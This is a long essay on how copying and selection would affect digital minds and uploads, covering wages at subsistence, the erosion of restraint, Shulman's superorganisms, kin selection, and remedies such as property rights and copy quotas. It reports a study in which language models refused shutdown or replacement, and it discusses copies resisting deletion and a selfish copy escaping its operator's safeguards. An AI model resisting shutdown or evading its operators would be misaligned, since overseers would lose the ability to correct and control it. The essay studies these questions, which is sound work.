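Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, explains why the past may be a poor guide. Economists have good evidence for two patterns. A larger population does not make labour less valuable in the long run, because people find new things to do, and higher demand for a manufactured product eventually makes it cheaper, because makers get better at producing it. A digital worker is both labour and a manufactured product, so one of these patterns has to fail. Hanson's argument in effect predicts that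 the price of digital workers will behave like that of a product.

### Are lives at subsistence worth living?

Hanson does not consider his forecast bleak. Poor uploads need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or physical pain, and they could have excellent entertainment outside work. Poverty would carry less shame because most of their neighbours would be poor too. Hanson also thinks an upload who makes copies at a low wage has shown that it prefers many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. He thinks such a world does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

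The argument from choice is weaker than it looks. Ann made her copies when the wage was above $50,000 and would never have agreed to make them at $12,500. The copies can retrain, run more slowly or stop, but they cannot reverse the decision to create them. Even Cal's consent counts for less than it seems to, since Cal's copies fill the profession because Cal was willing to accept so little.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes odd ways uploads might get leisure. One upload could spend every day on holiday and make a thousand copies each morning, which work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of holidays, yet 99.9% of the uploads alive at any moment are at work. Retirement could also be cheap. If a year at normal speed costs $100, an upload with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, and 1% interest would pay for it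 indefinitely. The upload would take about 19 years to experience one week of retirement.

Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone is really happy working 18 hours a day. He still objects, because people value more than contentment and full employment, both of which, he notes, *Brave New World* offers. He also worries that employers would adjust uploads' minds with the equivalent of permanent stimulants or direct control over the brain's reward centres. Such an upload might sincerely say it loved its job, but that would be poor evidence that its life was good.

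Hanson points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would find this comforting if it were their own child's future. Yet Caplan also calls a world of enslaved uploads a great outcome, because he doubts that uploads would be conscious, and if they weren't, nobody would suffer. Hanson's favourable view depends just as much on uploads being conscious, since uploads that felt nothing would not enjoy their lives.

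Hanson asks readers to consider this world from the uploads' point of view before they condemn it. But in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he tells anyone who studies the details and still wants to disown such descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

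## Whether voluntary restraint can last

In Hanson's argument, wages fall to subsistence because a few capable uploads, like Cal, keep agreeing to make copies. If every such mind declined while resources were still plentiful, inputs per copy would stop falling, and the six-step argument would fail at its fourth premise. Humans have done something close to this. Most couples could raise more children than they do, and Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the human population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

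Birth rates fell as countries grew richer, but O'Sullivan (2023) finds little historical support for the common view that rising incomes, education or city life caused the decline. If wealth did not lead people to have fewer children, there is less reason to expect it to lead digital minds to make fewer copies of themselves.

Human restraint may also be temporary. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that people who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, but only a weak wish for descendants as such. Before contraception, these desires were enough to keep families large. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning human desires have not yet adapted to current conditions. If technology and society stayed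 as they are for long enough, he would expect people to evolve a stronger wish for children or an aversion to birth control.

### How selection could undo restraint

According to Time's *Million-Year Prophecy*, the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that people who limit their families will be replaced by people who do not. He thought that only a strong world government could prevent this, and that no such government would last more than a few centuries.

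Darwin (1953) explained the mechanism in *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, in reply to a critic. Animals have strong instincts to mate and to care for their young, which together ensure a next generation. Contraception lets people satisfy the first instinct without producing young to care for. Those who still have large families will tend to be those who want children for their own sake. If their children share that wish, it becomes more common in each generation, without anyone suffering or dying early. A religion that forbids contraception could spread in the same way, since most children adopt their parents' creed.

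Darwin expected the change in instinct to take thousands of years, and he conceded that his argument would fail if contraception did not make families smaller. He wrote in the *Eugenics Review* and saw some benefit in compulsory contraception for certain people, but his argument about selection does not depend on those views.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) turned the argument into a general objection to relying on conscience. He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Similarly, if ten lineages share a data centre equally and one adds a copy, that lineage gets all of the copy's work and bears about a tenth of the crowding. So even a lineage that doesn't especially value having copies has a reason to make another.

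Appeals to conscience might help for a while, but some will respond more than others. Those who respond least leave the most descendants, so the appeals gradually remove conscience from the population. Hardin stressed that the result is the same whether children inherit the attitude through their genes or their upbringing, so the same reasoning would apply to software that passes on its goals in a file.

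Hardin underestimated how much people would restrain themselves in the short run. He wrote that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time. By 1994 Hanson was discussing population decline in Europe, although he regarded it as a temporary effect of rapid change.

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled where such selection would end. In their equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that produce the most surviving descendants, given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People still behave as if later generations' welfare counted as much as their own. According to Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, selection in the model also favours a preference for work and for accumulating capital. An equilibrium doesn't show how long a population would take to reach it, and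 that time can matter more to whether restraint lasts than the equilibrium itself.

### Ten doublings

Suppose there are a million digital copies. A thousand of them, or 0.1%, are enthusiasts who keep doubling in number, and the other 999,000 only replace copies that stop. After ten doublings there are 1,024,000 enthusiasts, slightly more than the number of restrained copies. After twenty there are about a billion, and the restrained copies make up less than 0.1% of the population, even though their number has not changed.

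More generally, let p be the enthusiasts' share at the start and s the difference between the two groups' growth rates. The groups are level after a time t:

t = ln((1 − p)/p)/s

The table below shows the results if the restrained group stays the same size. Its last column uses Malthus's 25-year doubling time for an unchecked human population.

| Enthusiasts at the start | Doublings until level | Doubling monthly | Doubling every 25 years |
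|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 3 months | 79 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 months | 249 years |
| One in a million | 20 | 20 months | 498 years |
| One in a billion | 30 | 30 months | 747 years |

Near-unanimous restraint therefore gains little time. Reducing the enthusiasts from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the delay.

These figures assume that the enthusiasts have room to grow. Suppose instead that a data centre has 1,000 places, all full, with one enthusiast and 999 restrained copies. Every copy eventually stops, and the operator fills the vacant places in proportion to how many new copies each group offers. If enthusiasts offer twice as many per member, the ratio of enthusiasts to restrained copies doubles each time the whole population turns over. After ten turnovers there are 506 enthusiasts, and the restrained group has shrunk to 494, about half its original size,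 without changing its behaviour.

Bostrom distinguishes these two outcomes because either could be called being outcompeted. In the full data centre, the restrained copies lose their inputs and eventually die out. In the growing population, they survive and their numbers do not fall, but their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the fast copiers would take resources that others could have put to better use. It is much less of a disaster for the restrained copies themselves, who can go on living above subsistence as long as they keep their own inputs.

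### Other values that do not pay

Restraint is one of many preferences that use up inputs without producing more copies. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sport and friendship among the things that may have helped our ancestors reproduce but might not help digital minds. In one of his scenarios, the most successful workers do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", and uploads who also wanted some fun would fall behind.

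In a second scenario, uploads buy more and more of their abilities from specialists. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module, then do the same with language, and finally pay another module to make its decisions. Uploads that preferred to think for themselves would lose out to more efficient rivals. Bostrom worries that this could lead to a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

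Bostrom does not predict either outcome. Human-like minds might prove efficient, if arithmetic, language and decision-making work best when they develop together. Play and art might also survive as displays of ability, like the peacock's tail, which shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it. But Bostrom doubts that we can count on such displays. Many exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need in order to reproduce. An auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly, perhaps using far fewer resources than a display would. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America publicly destroyed their wealth.

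Hanson thinks attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 to start and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $200,000, but otherwise runs out of money and ends. On average it returns twice its cost. An upload who sees the end of a copy as a death might refuse to make one. Another might compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experience since copying is lost. Hanson expects selection to favour the second attitude.

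Bostrom's and Hanson's examples support the claim that a preference becomes rarer if it consistently reduces a lineage's growth and the lineage's copies inherit it. Neither writer can show which preferences would reduce growth in an economy that does not exist yet. A refusal to copy is a safer example than a sense of humour, because it reduces the number of copies by definition.

### Do large families take over?

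Selection can wear down restraint only if members of a population differ in how readily they multiply and their offspring tend to share those differences. Those who multiply faster must also be able to get the inputs they need, and the process must continue for enough generations. Humans clearly meet the first condition. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman for about a century, while many other people choose to have none. The main dispute is over how well fertility passes from parents to children.

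Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put the heritability of fertility at 0.3, meaning genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in how many children people have. Most estimates for populations with low birth rates fall between 0.2 and 0.4. In one group of Danes born in 1968–69, people with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of the total but had 15.1% of the group's children by the end of 1994.

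The standard United Nations method assumes that fertility in such countries fluctuates around a long-run average. Collins and Page instead assumed that fertility is partly inherited. If four women have 0, 1, 2 and 5 children, the average woman has 2, but the average child grows up in a family of 3.75, because the largest family contains most of the children. In their model, fertility moves 30% of the way from the first average to the second in each generation.

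This change raises their median forecast of world fertility for 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and their forecast of world population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. Forecast fertility in Europe rises from 1.83 to 2.46. They put the chance that world population stabilises this century at under 5%, whereas an earlier forecast using the UN method put it at 30%.

The rebound follows largely from the model's setup. The model uses a spread of family sizes (the Poisson distribution) for which the second average is always one child higher than the first. This makes fertility rise by about 0.3 children per generation in every low-fertility country, apart from random variation, but fertility in developed countries has mostly fallen over the past half-century. Hanson also points out in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that the forecast assumes fertility would otherwise level off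 near replacement, where each generation just replaces itself. Other researchers expect it to fall much further.

Other demographers object that even a strong resemblance between parents and children does not guarantee growth. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters, more than enough to replace themselves, but a fifth of those daughters choose small families. Each woman then leaves only 0.96 daughters who keep up the tradition, so the group shrinks unless others join it. Even if women outside the group have an average of 0.33 daughters and a quarter of those daughters join, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

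High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. One set of 48 mostly developing countries accounts for about 60% of the world's births. In all but two of them, women born later have tended to have fewer children by the age of 30. Fertility has also fallen in each of 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Among both religious and non-religious American women, those born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children than those born in the 1940s.

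This evidence favors the critics for the coming decades. A single group with large families and few leavers could still cause a rebound eventually. If Hutterite families still had nine children, half of them girls, the group would keep growing even if three-quarters of each generation left. But human generations are long, and customs can change several times before selection has much effect. Hanson notes that the few centuries of rising incomes cover only about a dozen generations.

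### Faithful copies and fast generations

Digital copies that doubled every hour could go through a dozen generations in half a day. Human populations might avoid a rebound because children don't always inherit their parents' wish to have many children, but an exact copy starts out with the same wishes as its original. If nearly every copy keeps the wish to multiply, a lineage can keep growing with an average of only slightly more than one surviving copy per member.

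Lenders could speed up the process by looking for capable uploads willing to accept hard lives, since their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson adds that someone might try to make an upload's values more extreme with the digital equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting the upload from the same point after each attempt. He does not advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

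Exact copying can halt selection, as it did in some of Hintze's populations of tiny language models. If every program in a data centre descends from one that limits its own copying, exact copying prevents errors from producing a program that copies itself more freely. Bostrom suggests checking each copy several times against the original before running it.

Which of these effects matters more depends on the initial population. In a mixed population, exact copying preserves the differences between lineages, so selection can act on them quickly. Hanson expects that once the few most extreme early uploads dominate, values will change only as fast as individuals change with age or in response to hardship. If all the initial members were restrained, selection would have no differences in restraint to act on, and restraint could last much longer than it would among animals or people.

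It would be hard to start with a population of only restrained members. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. An AI developer has more control because it can run only a single model. That would make its own lineage uniform, but a rival developer could still release a model that multiplies faster.

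Copies can also lose their restraint after they are made, through what they learn. Suppose an operator replaces a million restrained copies every day, and one new copy in a billion later becomes an enthusiast. The operator can expect the first enthusiast after about 1,000 days. If its lineage then doubled monthly, it would be as numerous as the restrained copies in another 20 months. Checking each file when it is copied would not prevent this, because the file would still be a perfect copy.

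Bostrom proposes that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any later change that the original would not have wanted. An operator of AI instances could more simply restart each one from the same checked file and discard whatever it had learned. But the trusted copy would use resources, and the restarted instances would never accumulate experience. Bostrom warns that preventing every unwanted change might require a static society that bans experiments and improvements, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself.

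Upgrades also reintroduce variation. Exact copying preserves restraint within one version of a model, but a new version differs from the old one. Developers now release new generations every few months, and restraint could weaken with each release. A lineage could refuse upgrades to avoid this risk, but it would have to compete with newer models that do the same work better or more cheaply.

For today's AI systems, the owners' restraint matters more than the models', since the owners decide how many instances to run. If a model produced requests not to be copied, one that did not could replace it. Owners differ in how cautious they are, and a successful company's habits can spread when others imitate it or its employees found new firms. But companies copy habits less exactly than computers copy files. Companies can also all change their habits at the same time, much as families have become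 smaller in almost every group of Indian women.

### Reckless copiers lose too

Selection can work against those who make the most copies. Hardin notes that birds which produce too many young can end up with fewer descendants because they cannot feed them all. Hanson expects something similar among uploads. Those who copy themselves wildly would become more numerous at first but later fall behind in both wealth and numbers, because selection favours lineages that earn the best long-term return on what they spend.

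Suppose two lineages each have $10 million in savings, and a copy costs $10,000 a year to run. The first lineage immediately starts 1,000 extra copies, although there is no work for them. Its savings run out after a year, and those copies have to stop. The second lineage invests its money at 5% interest, which pays for 50 extra copies indefinitely. It has far fewer copies than the first lineage during the first year, but more from then on.

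This makes a population made up only of reckless copiers unlikely to last, but it doesn't ensure that restraint will last. Suppose a third lineage refuses to make copies even when they would earn more than they cost. It also gives up a profitable investment, so it grows more slowly than the second. Hanson expects uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves to end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. The most successful lineage would delay copying when waiting earned more, and stop only when another copy would no longer cover its cost.

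Hanson's reasoning also assumes that each lineage supports its copies with its own resources. Hardin makes the same point about human families: if parents who had too many children could draw only on their own resources, their families would bear the consequences, but a welfare state spreads the burden. In a data centre that gives every copy an equal ration, the first lineage's 1,000 idle copies could keep running and copying at everyone else's expense. Reckless copying would remain an advantage until the ration became too small to run on.

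A restrained lineage might try to keep up with its rivals by giving up restraint and copying as fast as they do until the rivalry ends, then returning to its own preferences. Until then, its members would live no better than anyone else. The lineage would also have to ensure that its successors still wanted to slow down afterward, which is easy if they are exact copies but difficult if they are redesigned to be better. A lineage that didn't care what its successors wanted could use the resources this takes to make more copies.

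## Whether copies that share a goal still compete

Exact copies of one mind can have the same wishes and still want incompatible things, even though starting with the same wishes seems to give them the least reason to compete.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 copies of one flood forecaster, and a power failure leaves enough electricity for only 600. If every copy wants accurate flood warnings to go out, they only have to work out which 600 should run, and the other 400 have no reason to object to stopping. If every copy wants to keep running, they compete for the 600 places. The wish "let me keep running" may be identical in every copy's file, but "me" refers to a different copy each time, so the copies want different outcomes.

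Copies that care only about the warnings still have to allocate the electricity, and they could do it badly. Anthropic's agents jammed a shared system even though none of them meant to obstruct the others. A simple rule would help, such as numbering the copies and stopping those above 600. Once the copies know the rule, none of them gains by breaking it. Copies that want to keep running could adopt the same rule, but the 400 it stops would have a reason to break it, so someone would have to enforce it.

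How an AI system responds to being replaced may depend partly on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues that defined what the word "I" meant for the model, such as its parameters or its current running process. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then asked each model whether it would approve its own shutdown if a replacement took over its work, and whether it would approve an extra copy of itself that brought no benefit to the task. The average approval rates were:

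| What the model took itself to be | Replacement by an identical copy | Replacement by an unrelated model | An extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its objective | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Models that identified with their running process usually refused to make way for a copy. Models that identified with something a copy could share usually agreed, but they were also about three times as likely as the original models to approve an extra copy of themselves. Part of that increase came from a general tolerance of copying, since they also became more willing to copy an unrelated model. If such models behaved the same way in practice, they would compete less with their own copies and more with everyone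 else. However, the models were answering hypothetical questions and had no way to act on their answers.

### Copies that give up their running time

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour uploads willing to stop running for the good of their group. He called a group of related uploads with this attitude a superorganism, and described several ways it could outperform uploads who wanted to survive.

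People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, distracted or bored. A superorganism could save an upload at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An upload who wanted to go on living would rather escape than be deleted after its task.

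A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep those that learned most, and delete the rest to make room for the next round. It could also test software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery, although most of these would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Shulman thinks such experiments could matter more than having well-rested workers, because their benefits accumulate.

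The same methods could keep copies loyal. The group could test a saved upload's motives thoroughly, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values. Its members could also keep their wages high by agreeing to limit their numbers, without needing a court to enforce the limit.

These advantages would matter most when wages were close to subsistence. In the earlier example of the contract lawyers, an upload's hardware costs $10,000 a year and its work earns $12,500. If one lineage's short-lived copies did twice as much work on the same hardware, they would earn $25,000. That lineage could bid hardware rent above $12,500, and uploads who insisted on longer lives could no longer afford to run.

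Shulman argues that some people already have attitudes that would make them willing to let individual copies of themselves be deleted. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

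Even an upload that cares only about its own future might make its copies less self-centred. If Ann expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself. Otherwise, each might harm the other for a small gain. So she has a reason to change their attitudes before they separate, if she knows how.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubting that the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks. Organisms and organisations often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a larger one. For example, a team is usually more united than a nation. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it, so copies that adapt to different work may come to value different things. Finding and correcting these changes could take a lot of resources.

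He also argues that restarting every worker from a single file would hold back innovation. If some copies of a lawyer learn tax law and others learn patent law, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The lineage could save whichever copy is best on average, but that copy may be worse in each field than the copy that specialized in it.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman describes, and he sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". Before making a copy, an upload could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Lineages would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from each other, and applying the same rules within each lineage would take little effort.

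Hanson is right that the advantages Shulman describes do not show how large a superorganism would become. A lineage might dominate one profession without spreading to all the others. Hanson's argument about contracts is less convincing, because a copy can change its mind after its original has agreed to the terms, and someone must then enforce the copy's ending. A copy that cares only about the work would accept its ending without being forced.

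They disagree less about how uploads would work from day to day. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also expects most uploads to be temporary copies deleted after a short task, and expects employers to copy whole teams together. Copying teams would partly solve the problem of specialists, since a saved team could include both the tax lawyer and the patent lawyer.

One reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that shared values help only if they are the right ones. A lineage whose members all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that value.

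### When helping a relative gains nothing

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how selection can favour animals that help their relatives at their own expense. According to Hamilton's rule, such behaviour spreads if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the helper. For exact copies, r is 1. The rule therefore favours even complete self-sacrifice if it produces more copies than it costs. If one copy stops so that three others can start, the lineage gains two.

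This simple calculation leaves out the copies that the new ones displace. In a full data centre, two additional copies must take two places from somebody, and some of those places may belong to the same lineage:

| Lineage's share of the data centre | Own copies displaced | Lineage's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

When the lineage already fills every place, sacrifice by some copies only transfers their running time to others. It may still get more work done, but it cannot increase the lineage's numbers, so selection does not favour it. As *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) explains, Hamilton's rule still works if relatedness is measured relative to local competitors. By that measure, a copy surrounded only by exact copies of itself is no more closely related to those it helps than to those it displaces.

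Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, found that local competition can also cancel the benefit of helping in a mixed population. Suppose that ten asexual females breed on each patch, and that 90% of their offspring stay there. A mother's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, including her own, is then about 0.37. If she gives up one offspring so that the females on her patch can have three more between them, helping should spread according to the simple version of Hamilton's rule, which leaves out local competition, because 0.37 × 3 − 1 is about +0.11.

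But the patch still has only ten breeding places, and the two additional offspring compete for them, often against the helper's other relatives. This competition reduces the benefit by about 0.60 and brings the total to −0.49, so helping should disappear. Taylor showed that at any rate of dispersal, this kind of help spreads only if the helper's own share of the benefit exceeds what she gives up. Here she gains 0.3 offspring and gives up 1.

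West, Pen and Griffin describe an extreme case among fig wasps in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*. The males of some species fight inside the fruit where they hatch, with jaws that can cut off a rival's head. They mate only with females from the same fruit, so when one brother gains mates, equally close relatives lose them, on average. Across species, researchers found no significant link between how closely related the males were and how badly they injured each other.

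Helping can still spread if the extra offspring compete somewhere else. Taylor notes that selection can favour help given just before the young disperse. More generally, *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains that cooperation evolves only if individuals are more closely related to those they cooperate with than to those they compete with. A digital lineage could meet this condition by cooperating in one data centre and sending the additional copies to others. Its members' sacrifices would then increase its numbers, because the additional copies would take places from other lineages.

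A developer could train a cooperative attitude directly into a model instead of waiting for selection to produce it in the copies. Like restraint, this attitude could last as long as every copy shared it.

### Copies that grow apart

Copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents built on the same model talk to one another for days. Each agent had a written character description and kept its own memories. Giving an agent another's memories moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. Swapping the character descriptions had a slightly smaller effect.

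In an earlier experiment, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) started ten agents without memories or assigned personalities (*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*). Nine fell into the same category on a personality test at the start, but after 100 steps the ten were spread across five categories. This is weak evidence, because the model was small and many of the initial scores were close to the boundary between categories.

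Neither experiment tested whether agents became less willing to make way for each other. But if memories account for much of the difference between copies, restoring the original memories should remove much of it. That supports Shulman's proposal to replace working copies regularly.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests a way to measure how much is lost when a copy is deleted. He treats a mind as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece among all the minds that hold it. Suppose two copies hold the same 100 equally important pieces. If an operator deletes one, no information is lost, because the other still holds every piece. If one copy has gained ten memories of its own, deleting it destroys 10 of its 110 pieces, or about 9%, and if it has gained 100, deleting it destroys half of its pieces.

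Hendrycks therefore expects temporary copies to have more reason to resist deletion the longer they run separately, and suggests merging or deleting them early. How much reason they have depends on what they value. A copy that identifies only with its own running process might regard another copy as a rival from the start. Having the same identity also does not settle whose welfare counts. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

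Experience can also lead copies to disagree about facts while their goals stay the same. Suppose two copies of a vaccine designer both want to save as many lives as possible. One spends a year on malaria and the other on dengue, and each becomes convinced that its own project deserves most of the processors. Neither wants the processors for its own benefit, so better evidence could resolve their disagreement, whereas it would not resolve a dispute between two copies that each wanted to survive.

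Cancer is an example of competition within a lineage. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, and most limit their own growth for the benefit of the body. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes cancer as a breakdown of this cooperation, often after mutations that help a cell multiply at the body's expense. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, cancer cells divide when they should stop, survive when they should die and take more than their share of resources. In advanced cancers, they may cooperate again, but for the benefit of the tumour.

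Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, discuss two common safeguards against such conflict in animals. The body grows from a single cell, so its cells start out almost identical, and only a separate group of cells can produce the next generation. An operator could imitate both by starting every copy from one checked file and never duplicating a copy already in use. A copy that became selfish would then leave no descendants, unless it found a way around the rule. Howe and colleagues note that many organisms thrive without either safeguard, so other forms of control may also work. But unlike a tumour, which usually dies with its host, a selfish digital copy could survive by moving to another data centre.

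### Rivalry between lineages

A shared goal can end competition within a digital lineage while making that lineage a stronger competitor against others. Shulman's superorganisms outbid other uploads because their members do not compete with one another. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that clans of copies would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than human families do, and could do more damage than families to the firms, cities and nations they belong to. A manager might, for example, favour her own copies over better-qualified applicants.

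Shulman also describes a war in which either of two countries could destroy the other by attacking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. People who wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism might accept the losses, because it could replace its members as it built new hardware, partly with resources taken from the defeated country.

Goals about the world can also create more demand for resources than a wish to survive. An upload that only wants to keep running may need just one secure computer. A lineage that wants to cure every disease can use a thousand more, and may see another lineage's leisure as a waste of processors. Its members would compete for those processors to help patients, but the other lineage would lose as much as it would to selfish competitors.

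Two lineages would avoid this conflict if they wanted the same outcome. If both wanted to save as many lives as possible, whoever saved them, they would only have to decide how to divide the work. But if the members of each lineage wanted "our lineage" to prosper, they would want different outcomes, because the phrase would refer to a different group in each lineage. The members of each could agree completely among themselves and still have no reason to give way to the other lineage.

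Shulman suggests that superorganisms might overcome their rivalry by enforcing treaties. Each could contribute copies with known, stable values to joint inspection teams. After each inspection, the teams would return to their saved states, so they could not use what they learned against the country they had inspected. Such teams might eventually enforce limits on copying worldwide. But Shulman warns that a government could use the same methods to assign a loyal copy to watch every resident and replace each watcher before its loyalty weakened.

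## Whether rules and ownership can stop the squeeze

Inspectors like the ones Shulman imagines could limit copying even among minds that want more copies. The premise that only a shortage of inputs stops copying would then be false. Property law is a milder remedy that sets no limit on copying but can make each lineage pay for its own growth.

### Two lineages with half each

Suppose a data centre supplies 204,800 units of computing power, and a copy needs one unit to keep running. Two lineages of 100 copies each own half the supply, so every copy has 1,024 units. One lineage then doubles ten times, while the other stays at 100 copies.

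| | At the start | After ten doublings, if ownership holds | After ten doublings, if all copies share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the growing lineage | 100 | 102,400 | 102,400 |
| Units for each of them | 1,024 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies in the restrained lineage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units for each of them | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 |

If ownership holds, each member of the growing lineage ends up with about a thousandth of what it began with, and the other lineage loses nothing. If access to the data centre is open, like the pasture Hardin described, both lineages are squeezed. The restrained lineage's total falls from 102,400 units to about 200, and the growing lineage gets the rest.

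With secure ownership, as with the planner's fixed rations in the earlier example, a lineage that copies itself dilutes its own share instead of taking from other lineages. How far the dilution spreads within the lineage depends on whether its members own resources jointly or individually. If the lineage holds its half in common, one member that keeps copying itself can impoverish the other 99. If each member owns 1,024 units and must support its copies from them, that member's branch can grow to 1,024 copies at subsistence, while the other 99 members keep what they had.

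Even perfect property rights would leave the typical copy poor, because they protect lineages that limit their numbers but don't stop others from multiplying into poverty. In the example, 99.9% of all copies live at subsistence because nearly all belong to the lineage that kept growing. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18* similarly argues that in a society of self-supporting lineages, most minds will live in the crowded ones unless those are rare.

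Owning processors may not be enough to protect a lineage that still has to buy electricity and replacement chips. When a crowded lineage bids up those prices, the owner must pay more or run less. The owner can at least rent out spare processors, which will also have become more valuable, but a lineage that rents everything has no such protection.

Property rights also last only as long as someone enforces them. Bostrom warns that powerful newcomers might rob other minds in a coup or in many small thefts, or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that such upheavals could happen much more often in a digital society. If a war, revolution or expropriation happened once a century on average, and digital life sped history up a thousandfold, there would be one about every five weeks.

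### Quotas on copies

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would restrict reproduction, because a few people would otherwise have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. They argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds. One option is to set a quota and issue permits to reproduce. If the supply of computing power doubled every nine months, a government could issue enough permits for the population to grow by 8% a month without reducing anyone's share.

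A quota on the number of copies would not limit how much computing power each one used. A mind running a thousand times faster than another would still need only one permit, but perhaps a thousand times the hardware. A quota on computing power would limit this use directly. It might also be easier to enforce, since a large data centre is harder to hide than a file.

To enforce either quota, a government would have to keep a register and inspect computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor even privately owned machines if they could run digital minds. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that forgets what it saw, as in Shulman's inspection teams. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. However, Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography may make some activities easier to hide.

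Hidden copies could also multiply between inspections. If their number doubles every month, inspectors have to remove half of them each month to stop the total from growing. If it doubles every hour, they have to do this hourly until the copies run out of hidden hardware.

Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploads would only delay them until some country allowed them. Computers would become cheaper during the delay, so the eventual change would be more sudden and the first uploads would have a bigger advantage over latecomers. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it is less persuasive against a quota, which would let the change begin early and proceed gradually.

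### An endowment for each new copy

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. If a copy costs $10,000 a year to run and savings earn 5% interest, a $200,000 bond would support it indefinitely. The law would have to require that the copy own this money free of debt, because otherwise a lender could supply the bond and recover it from the copy's wages, much as lenders fund copying in Hanson's argument.

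A cash bond might fail when copies most needed it, because hardware shortages raise rents. If the cost of running a copy doubled, the interest would pay for only half of it. An endowment of processors would be safer. In the data-centre example, if every copy had to own at least 100 units, the growing lineage would have to stop at 1,024 copies. Each copy would have a hundred times what it needed to subsist, so this rule would prevent poverty within the lineage as well as between lineages.

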